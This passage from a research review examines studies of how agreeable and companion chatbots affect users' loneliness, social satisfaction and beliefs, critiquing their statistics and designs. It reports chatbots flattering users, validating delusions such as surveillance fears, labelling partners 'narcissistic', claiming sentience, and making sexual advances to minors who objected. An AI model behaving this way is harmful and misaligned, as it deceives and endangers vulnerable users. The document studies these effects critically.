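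The researchers cleared the chat history after every session, so no chatbot could refer to anything the participant had said two days earlier.

### What three weeks of agreement changed

The table compares the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two chatbots had the same effect.

| Outcome with the agreeable chatbot | Effect size (d) | p |
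|---|---|---|
| Smaller preference for people over AI as advisers | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Smaller gap between feeling understood by people and by AI | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
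| Rating oneself above the people one knows | 0.11 | 0.080 |

Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. This difference is equivalent to about one in five people in the agreeable group answering one point lower. With about 340 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

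The estimate may also be too high. Satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure, not one of the four main outcomes. The researchers corrected the p-value for comparing several groups, but apparently not for examining several outcomes. Groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more, so a true effect of 0.1 would reach significance only if the trial happened to overestimate it.

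The result on advice is somewhat firmer, because it was one of the main outcomes. Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller with the agreeable chatbot. Shi and colleagues similarly found that people who confided in ChatGPT for a month became more willing to choose an AI.

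Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the agreeable chatbot. Most of this difference came from the agreeable group feeling more understood by the AI, since the two groups felt about equally understood by other people.

Participants also felt slightly more understood by both chatbots over the weeks, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though, relationship-seeking chatbots lost some of their appeal over time. Perhaps people tire of agreement more slowly than they tire of a chatbot's jokes and claims to have feelings, but the two trials also used different models and questions.

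### Humility and certainty

The null result on intellectual humility is informative because a change in either direction was plausible. Earlier research had found that people become more humble about their opinions when a partner makes them feel understood, apparently because they have less need to defend themselves. An agreeable chatbot might do the same, or it might convince users that they are usually right. Ibrahim and colleagues found neither effect. Their estimate has a margin of error of about 0.15 in each direction, which rules out a moderate average effect but not a small one.

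But self-reported humility is a poor guide to how people handle evidence, and the trial included no test of belief revision.

Certainty did not build up over the three weeks either. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt surer of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly surer than users of the neutral one. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with criticism, so they left open whether agreement made people surer or criticism made them less sure. The trial's results suggest that much of the difference in certainty may come from criticism making people less sure.

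This trial is not a good test of the delusional spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, because their simulated user returns to the same question up to 100 times. A participant in this trial might discuss a sister on Monday, a job offer on Wednesday and bad sleep on Friday, so no single belief has much chance to grow. Rathje and colleagues found that single conversations made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average, but the twelve conversations in this trial produced no clear effect of that kind.

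### Why feeling understood may not be the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives because it made them feel almost as understood as friends and family did, which is a specific form of the raised-standard hypothesis. They tested this with a mediation analysis, as Guingrich and Graziano did for anthropomorphism. The agreeable chatbot narrowed the gap between how understood people felt by friends and family and by the chatbot by 0.43 points. The published figures imply that, among people who had the same chatbot, each point by which the gap was smaller was associated with about 0.18 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two effects gives an estimated drop in satisfaction of 0.079 points (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.135), or 41% of the total difference.

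Random assignment supports the first link but not the second. For example, a participant who fell out with her husband in the second week, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, would feel less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and would also be less satisfied with her social life.

Another problem is that the gap combines two ratings, one for AI and one for people. The agreeable chatbot mainly raised the rating for AI, but satisfaction with one's social life might depend only on the rating for people. If so, the gap would still be linked to both the chatbot and satisfaction, and the analysis would find a pathway where none exists. The researchers report that feeling understood by AI did not by itself explain the lower satisfaction. They take this as a sign that people were making a comparison, but the same result would be expected if the AI rating had no bearing on satisfaction.

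Analysing the two ratings separately would help show whether people compare the chatbot with their friends. If they do, then among participants who feel equally understood by their friends, those who feel more understood by the chatbot should be less satisfied. To establish the cause, an experimenter would still have to change how understood people feel without changing anything else about the chatbot.

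The researchers ran similar analyses of the shift in whom people would ask for advice. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares add up to 141%, so they must overlap, probably because all three ratings reflect the same pleasant conversation. Increased certainty did not account for the shift.

### Compared with no chatbot at all

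The difference in satisfaction is between two groups that both used a chatbot, so it does not show that agreement made anyone's social life less satisfying than it had been. The group without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys that tracked satisfaction. If people without a chatbot would have averaged 5.70, the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.51, the agreeable chatbot made no difference and the neutral one raised satisfaction, perhaps by encouraging people to see a quarrel from the other side.

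The group without a chatbot is a more useful comparison for emotional well-being. The three chatbots did not differ in their effects on it, and people who used any of them did slightly better than people who used none, although Ibrahim and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the difference. Describing a problem every other day may itself make people feel better, and the group without a chatbot had no such task.

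*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* tested the effects of giving up AI. Social satisfaction rose by 0.14 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for one day, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.053). This difference is similar in size to the effect in the three-week trial. But 84% of the participants who gave up AI used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. People who gave up AI also saw more of other people, whereas the agreeable chatbot left social time unchanged. The two effects may therefore have different causes.

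### Which chatbot people choose

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three chatbots. Each participant described a personal situation, had a three-turn conversation with each chatbot, and picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The chatbots were labeled only Model A, B and C, in random order. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected if they had no preference.

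People who preferred the agreeable chatbot were more likely than those who preferred the challenging one to say that their choice had understood them best and was easier to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

Naveed and Fain point out that truthfulness is among the most common answers when researchers ask people what they want from AI. The choices in this study do not necessarily contradict that. Someone who has just described a painful break-up may want company more than advice, and may still want the truth about a tax form. Participants could also notice kindness within three turns, but could hardly find out whether the advice was any good. The neutral chatbot may have seemed unusually cold because a program had removed its supportive phrases,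 and participants could not choose a chatbot that had been told to sympathise warmly and then disagree.

The published statistics imply that at least a fifth of participants chose the challenging chatbot. LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) were similarly divided about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. One complained that AI tended to act "as a 'yes man'", while others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people. If this pattern holds generally, the most agreeable chatbots will tend to attract the users with the fewest people to contradict them.

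Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style will do little to reduce sycophancy, and that developers will have to change the models themselves. The study supports the first conclusion for people choosing on first impressions, but it did not test whether they would choose differently after a warning about the effects of constant agreement.

### What it means for tolerance for disagreement

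Satisfaction with social life is only loosely related to tolerance for disagreement, but the results bear on theories of how tolerance might fall. Satisfaction was lower but social contact was not, as the raised-standard hypothesis predicts. This counts against the idea that agreeable chatbots quickly displace human company. But if people had come to judge their friends by a higher standard, they should also have felt less understood by them. The trial found no clear sign of this, though it could have missed a small effect.

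The chatbot's advice might matter more than any change in what users expect from friends. The researchers found that the agreeable chatbot gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other two, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Someone who acts on such advice twelve times could cause friction even if their expectations of friends stay the same.

The trial offers a little direct evidence about tolerance for disagreement. The challenging chatbot questioned people's reasoning about their own lives for three weeks, and its users were not significantly more likely to drop out than users of the other two. Across the three groups, 84% completed all 12 sessions. Participants had a financial reason to stay, including a $10 bonus for finishing, and they could close the window when a session was over. Still, the tolerance for a polite chatbot's criticism that Cheng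 and colleagues saw in one conversation seems to last for weeks. The planned comparisons did not test whether this makes people better at taking contradiction from people they know, because they compared the agreeable chatbot with each of the others but did not compare the challenging chatbot with the neutral one.

### From three weeks to many months

The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early in the trial and then held steady. This looks more like a quick adjustment than an effect that builds with each conversation, which should have kept growing. But participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot was still rising when the trial ended. If that feeling does lower satisfaction with other people, satisfaction could fall further in later months. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the long-term course as an open question.

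In the deactivation trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a larger drop in loneliness when they gave up AI, while their usual daily use made no difference. Some effects may accumulate over months or years, or early adopters may differ from people who joined later. The reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after participants could use AI again, but they reported using it less than the comparison group, so the result does not show what happens when people fully return to their old habits.

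Some people could also have been affected much more than the average of 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether their main outcomes varied with the strength of participants' social networks, their agreeableness or their existing trust in AI advice, and found no such differences. That is mildly reassuring, but a trial needs far more people to detect a difference between subgroups than an average effect of the same size.

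A companion chatbot that someone has used for a year differs from the chatbot in this trial mainly in what it remembers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* that a stored profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement by 45%. The agreeable chatbot in this trial was already instructed to agree, so memory might have added little. That chatbot was probably more consistently agreeable than most ordinary products, so in that respect the trial may overstate what a typical user experiences.

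Clearing the history also gave the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe little time to develop, since no session lasted more than 20 turns. A companion chatbot with a long memory can bring up last month's grievance against a brother before the user does, and can treat an earlier guess about the brother's motives as fact.

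## Surveys and studies that follow companion users over time

The companion trials ended within about a month, but many people keep a companion for a year or more. To learn about longer use, researchers survey people who already have one. These users weren't randomly assigned to have a companion, so every result has to be checked against the possibility that they were different to begin with.

### A year with Character.AI

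*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. About twelve months later, 439 of them answered again. Half had already used the app for more than a year at the first survey, so the study provides little evidence of how people change when they first start using it.

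The researchers measured three dimensions of engagement:

- Interaction intensity combines daily time with how far the chatbots have become part of everyday life. One statement is "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine".
- Companionship use is whether people use the chatbots mainly for company, or describe the relationship that way in their own words.
- Self-disclosure is how readily people open up, as in "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot".

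The well-being score was the average of six ratings, each from 1 to 7, for life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more intensively a year later (standardised coefficient 0.43), to use them more for companionship (0.32) and to disclose more to them (0.28). About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

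Initial intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, with coefficients of −0.03 or −0.04. Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect link. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and those who were heavier users at the second survey reported lower well-being. The indirect estimates were −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for companionship use and self-disclosure, all fairly close to the significance threshold (p = 0.025 to 0.048). Through this indirect link, a difference of one standard deviation in initial intensity predicts a difference of less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point well-being scale.

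#### How much time with other people explains

Zhang and colleagues then tested the displacement hypothesis. At the second survey, participants reported how long they had spent with other people in person each day, from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours. More engaged users spent less time with others (−0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between engagement and well-being of about −0.02.

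The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains why engaged users reported lower well-being. Their coefficients suggest that it accounts for only about 30% of the link between engagement and well-being. After they controlled for in-person time, a link of −0.05 or −0.06 remained, more than twice the size of the indirect link through in-person time. The remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but a weak link can lose significance by shrinking only a little.

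A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only at the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. That time included contact with classmates and coworkers, so someone who started working from home might report less contact, feel worse and spend their evenings with a chatbot. The analysis would show the same pattern even if chatbot use had not replaced any time with other people.

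Zhang and colleagues tried to approximate chatbot use during the year by combining answers from the two surveys in different proportions. The link between use and well-being was negative in every version, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This pattern would appear if recent use harmed well-being, or if people turned to the chatbot because they had recently become unhappy.

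#### What losing 63% of the sample may do

Much of the loss occurred because nearly 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website that recruits people for paid studies, and the researchers could not contact them again. But the study also lost happier people and heavier users disproportionately. The odds of returning were 27% lower for each increase of one standard deviation in initial well-being, and 37% lower for the same increase in intensity of use.

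The raw averages for life satisfaction, 4.99 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, misleadingly suggest a steep decline. The first average includes everyone, but the second includes only those who returned, who had been less happy from the start.

Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning from their first answers, but the correction cannot use what happened to people afterwards. Suppose that over the year 50 of 100 heavy users became happier and 50 became unhappier. If 25 of the unhappier ones returned and only 12 of the happier ones did, about two-thirds of the heavy users in the second survey would have got worse, compared with half of all heavy users. The survey could also understate the decline, because someone in a crisis may stop answering. Overstating it seems somewhat more likely here, since unhappier people were more likely to return.

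### Which came first

Suppose a man grows tired of friends who cancel plans and argue about politics, and feels lonelier after every dinner with them. He stops going in January, downloads a companion app in March, and by autumn talks to it for two hours a day. A single survey in October would find heavy chatbot use, little human contact, low well-being and little patience with argument, but it would not show that the last three began before he used the chatbot.

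This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect came first and led to the supposed cause. A second survey helps only if the first takes place early enough. If researchers first reach the man in April, he already has both the habit and the problem.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. Repeated surveys can better show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first than a single survey can. People who felt less connected, on a broad measure of social connection, later used chatbots more for social purposes, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

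However, greater chatbot use did predict more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Both results could be right if lonely people turn to chatbots and then feel somewhat lonelier. But one question is a noisier measure than a full scale, and Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

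### Replika users on Reddit

Old social media posts let researchers study people from before they began using a chatbot. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They collected all the posts these users made in the year before and the year after their first contribution to a Replika forum. The comparison groups were 13,016 people from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and 17,191 people from general forums about films and cute animals.

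The researchers used two techniques to make the comparison fairer. In the first, called matching, they estimated from each person's earlier activity how likely that person was to become a Replika user, then compared users with non-users who had a similar likelihood. A user who had often written about depression would be compared mostly with non-users who had done the same.

The second technique, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose Replika users mention loneliness in 4 posts per 1,000 before they join the forum and 7 afterwards, while the matched group goes from 4 to 5. The users' rate rose by 3 and the matched group's by 1, so the estimated effect of Replika is an increase of 2 posts per 1,000. Subtracting the matched group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a pandemic winter.

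After joining, Replika users expressed more emotion, wrote more readably and focused more on relationships with others, but they also used more language about grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that their posts contained more signs of depression than those of the comparison groups.

Some of these changes are hard to classify as good or bad. More writing about grief could mean that someone feels worse, or that they have begun to talk about a death. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness openly may also change what a person writes, even if the chatbot has no effect.

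A difference-in-differences estimate is accurate only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. The researchers' interviews give reason to doubt this because, according to Aalto University, people often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone who joins a Replika forum just after a break-up would write lonelier posts with or without the chatbot, and matching on the previous year's posts cannot correct for that.

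The date of a first forum post is also only a rough guide to when someone began using Replika. If a person had used it for six months before posting, those months would be counted as part of the "before" period, which would tend to hide a real effect, good or bad.

### How quickly people bond with a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions. They then had 110 of these users talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had only a brief instruction to be a companion who listens and responds.

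After the first session, participants rated their attachment to the new chatbot only 0.30 points lower than their attachment to their own companion on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.79 in the second week, then shrank to 0.37 and later 0.24. Other ratings changed similarly. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can bond with a generic chatbot within weeks.

The small gap after one session suggests another explanation, that people may have brought their feelings about their own companion to the new chatbot. Their ratings of their own companion did predict their ratings of the new one. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and those who disliked the new chatbot may have dropped out. Even after four weeks, participants saw their relationship with the new chatbot as much less close and special than the one they already had (a difference of 0.81 points).

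Carrying over an old bond is different from forming a new one, but it also matters for prolonged use. If experienced users quickly treat any chatbot as a companion, moving from a dedicated app to a general assistant may not reduce their reliance much. A study that included people with no previous companion could show how fast a first bond forms. Hwang and colleagues measured attachment, engagement and dependence, but did not test whether participants' beliefs about anything else changed.

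### Heavy users who are not lonely

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness (a correlation of 0.10), but the link was no longer significant after adjustment for personality, social network and other factors. Frequency of use was not significantly linked to loneliness. These overall results can hide users who do well and users who do badly. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason people gave for starting, and only 12% of the reasons given were about companionship.

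The researchers then used a clustering program to sort people with similar answers into seven profiles.

| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 15% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Average to low | Low |
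| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Minimal | Average |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users both scored high on problematic use, such as losing control over the habit. The fulfilled dependent users had longer sessions, but they also had adequate social ties and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. The lonely moderate users socialised little and preferred chatbots to humans. This counts against a simple rule that more hours with a companion make people lonelier.

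The profiles are less distinct than their names suggest. A standard measure of how well people fit their assigned group runs from −1 to 1, and it averaged −0.04, so the typical person was about as close to a neighbouring profile as to their own. The program also sorted people partly by traits related to loneliness, so some groups were bound to be lonelier than others. Because the survey took place only once, it is unknown whether fulfilled users stay fulfilled or become lonely later. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an extended version of the paper, notes that the researchers did not ask whether people were receiving mental health treatment.

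Other evidence supports the broad idea that existing ties matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Here too, the low well-being may have preceded the companion use.

### Gains and harms in users' own words

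Interviews can show how conversations with a chatbot might carry over into the rest of someone's life, which surveys with fixed answers cannot. All 15 Replika users interviewed by Manoli and colleagues reported mental health benefits, and some described a specific change in how they dealt with people. A 40-year-old woman with a visible disability had been going out as little as she could. She and her Replika wrote a plan for leaving the house, and she could text the chatbot if she needed help. A 50-year-old woman said her Replika had eased her anxiety around people and made her more confident in public.

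The first account closely resembles the secure-base hypothesis, which holds that a dependable source of comfort makes it easier to face other people. Yuan and colleagues heard similar accounts of users who rehearsed social situations and gained confidence, but also heard of users who came to rely too much on the chatbot or withdrew from people.

About a third of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed also reported harm. One man hid his Replika from family and friends because, he said, "They would think I am crazy". A woman who had begun using ChatGPT for her studies came to rely on it for everything and felt she could no longer think for herself. Three Replika users had disturbing experiences during role-play, and one had nightmares for days after the chatbot unexpectedly described sexualised violence.

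These accounts suggest how such changes might come about, but they cannot show that the chatbot caused them. Several of the people interviewed had started after a divorce or a move to a new city, and many would have felt better within a year anyway. People who got nothing out of a companion had probably stopped using it, so the interviews would have missed them.

### Teenagers

Companion chatbots could affect teenagers differently from adults, because teenagers are still learning how to manage friendships and quarrels. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. A language model had used clues such as mentions of exams or parents to classify the posters as probably aged 13 to 17, but nobody verified their ages. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the posters' privacy.

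One user reported sometimes having trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played, and one of them was uncomfortable with how far this had gone.

Confusing the source of a memory is common and usually harmless, as when people wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about it. It would be more worrying if a teenager attributed a chatbot character's insult to a friend and acted on it. Researchers could test for this by mixing events from a user's chat logs with events from their daily life and asking the user which were which. They would also need a comparison group who read novels or played role-playing games, since these also leave vivid memories of things that never happened.

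Some people felt obliged to a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. A questionnaire about whether chatbots have feelings would have missed this problem because the user's factual belief was correct.

Posts described both good and bad effects on human relationships. One user said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations, almost exactly as the raised-standard hypothesis predicts. Another had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. A third found it less awkward to try out new pronouns in a chat than with a person.

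The harms included lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Some chatbots continued making unwanted sexual advances after users said they were underage or told the chatbot to stop. But some young users, including one who had lost access to an app that helped with their mental health, valued the comfort enough to object to age restrictions.

The number of such posts does not measure how common any of these experiences are. The researchers were studying over-reliance, so their search favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or social problems. Teenagers who chat with a character briefly and casually also have little reason to write about it. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a survey in which seeing the chatbot as a friend did not significantly predict how much students used it. They seemed to treat it more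 as a way of coping than as a companion.

### Arguments with partners and friends

None of these researchers used a scale of tolerance for disagreement. Two of the studies asked a related question, about how easily people open up to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that "I can be more open when communicating with character chatbots", and Manoli and colleagues included the statement "I am willing to admit my worst mistakes to" the chatbot. Someone could agree with either statement because a chatbot does not argue, because it keeps what they say private or because it is available at any hour. Liu and colleagues came closer by asking when and why people preferred a chatbot to a human, but they did not measure how people handled disagreement.

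In interviews by Manoli and colleagues, a 71-year-old Replika user worried that an AI partner "removes the element of negotiation from a mutual relationship", and that people grow less without negotiation. He was talking about a danger to society and did not say that he had become less patient himself. A 43-year-old man had stopped looking for human dates after he began using Replika, which gave him what he needed "without the hassle". The hassles he listed were emotional baggage, medical problems and pets he was allergic to, so avoiding arguments may have been only a small part of the appeal.

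The 50-year-old woman who had become more confident in public once asked her Replika whether unconditional love should lead it to recommend that she delete the app. It said it wanted a week or two of holiday. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, and later erased the conversation from its memory. A companion can evidently cause real conflict, but the user can then erase the chatbot's memory of it, whereas two sisters who quarrel both remember what was said and have to find a way to live with it.

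Erasing a quarrel could leave a person with less practice at repairing one, yet this woman also said she found it easier to be around people. Nearly all the Replika users in the study said they would still prefer human relationships when possible. To find out whether a companion changes how people argue, researchers would have to reach them before they start using one. They could ask participants to describe their last disagreement with a partner or friend, how long they stayed in the conversation and who made contact afterwards, and ask the partner or friend the same questions. Repeating this every few months would show whether participants' patience fell after they started using the chatbot or had already been falling, as it had for the man who stopped going to dinner.

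## Conversation records and tests with scripted users

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and choose to report. Chat records show what the user and the chatbot wrote, so they are better evidence of what users are exposed to, but they seldom show what a user believed before the chat or did afterward, which makes them weaker evidence of change in users.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

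Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured "reality distortion potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. They used four levels:

- None: the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
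- Mild: it lets a minor error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
- Moderate: it validates a questionable belief or leaves a misperception unchallenged.
- Severe: it confirms a delusional belief, for example about a government plot, or makes up information.

To protect users' privacy, the study used language models to read the conversations. One model filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as severe.

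The ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Rating every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe cases. Because severe cases are rare, even small errors can distort their count. If the second model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up two-thirds of the conversations rated severe. The filter lowered the count, because it removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

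The rate per user could differ greatly from the rate per conversation. If severe cases fell at random, someone who had 250 conversations a year would have about a one-in-six chance of at least one that year. They more likely cluster among people who keep returning to the same worry, so most users never have one and a few have many. The researchers could not check this because they analysed each conversation separately.

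#### Personal topics

Personal conversations carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% each for health and society and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. These percentages overstate how often reality distortion came up, because they also include conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

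Claude distorted reality most often by validating what the user already believed, next most often by giving false precision about things nobody could know, and rarely by inventing facts. The most frequent subject was what other people think or feel, which a chatbot can seldom check. Most of these conversations also escalated, as the user asked for validation, received it and built on it. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent dozens of exchanges treating technical glitches and coincidences at work as proof of surveillance.

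In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the users should leave them. Users almost always asked for such verdicts and seldom disputed them. Someone who accepts that a partner is a narcissist may then treat the partner's objections as symptoms and stop considering whether they are fair. This is a guess, because the researchers did not study users' later arguments with their partners.

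#### Signs that users believed it

Potential is a judgement about the conversation and does not measure change in the user. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes", or had acted on one, for instance by confronting supposed conspirators. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100.

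The researchers consider this a lower limit, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. But some of these users may have arrived already convinced and thanked Claude only for agreeing. One can seldom tell from a single transcript whether a user was already convinced.

The signs were more common when users seemed strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. That fits the idea that a close bond makes people easier to influence. However, the same language model rated both the attachment and the belief from the same text, so a dramatic tone could have raised both ratings.

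#### Users' approval

In more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. If developers train on such ratings, they may reward the chatbot for agreeing with users.

Conversations in which users regretted acting on Claude's help had much lower ratings than average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Someone who sends a badly judged message soon learns of the mistake from an angry reply. A false belief about what a colleague secretly thinks may never be tested in this way, which could be why users who hold one remain satisfied.

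Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers do not know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published figures on users' apparent condition, whereas Anthropic's researchers mainly rated the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI drew up a taxonomy of warning signs for *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. The taxonomy covers psychiatric emergencies, such as psychosis or mania, and milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. Clinicians reviewed its focus areas, and OpenAI then estimated how often such signs appear in ChatGPT conversations.

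OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

With 800 million weekly users at the time, these rates come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. At the same rates, the totals would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

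OpenAI cautioned that the numbers are rough and the categories overlap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The numbers also depend on what people type, so they could include a novelist drafting a paranoid character's diary and miss a person who has learned to hide their suspicions.

Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because among any 800 million people, many will be psychotic or manic in a given week, and some of them will use a popular chatbot.

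### The logs of 19 people with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users, all of whom showed signs of delusion. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI had briefly made more sycophantic in April 2025.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. A Google language model then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match.

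By this coding, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of chatbot messages contained a marker of sycophancy. The researchers also report a figure of more than 70%, apparently averaged across users so that the longest logs would not dominate.

#### How far to trust the coding

The researchers checked 560 messages by hand, about half of which the language model had marked as matches. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of them. Its kappa was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters had a kappa of 0.613 with one another, only slightly higher, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task.

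Some codes were much less reliable. The language model's agreement with people was barely better than chance (0.08) on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82.

In a later analysis of almost the same messages, the researchers reported that about a third of the user messages the language model marked as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters. The model also did not mark a fifth of the messages that did seem delusional to most raters. If these error rates held throughout the logs, the true share of delusional user messages would be closer to 13%.

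#### What the percentages can show

The study lacks the comparison needed to interpret its sycophancy figure. One marker, restating the user's point to show understanding, appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages, but a counsellor does this too, and a chatbot helping with a tax form might do the same. Attributing grand significance to users or their ideas, which appeared in 37.5%, is harder to defend. One chatbot described a user's insight as the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Without logs from people who came to no harm, it is unclear how unusual even this behaviour was.

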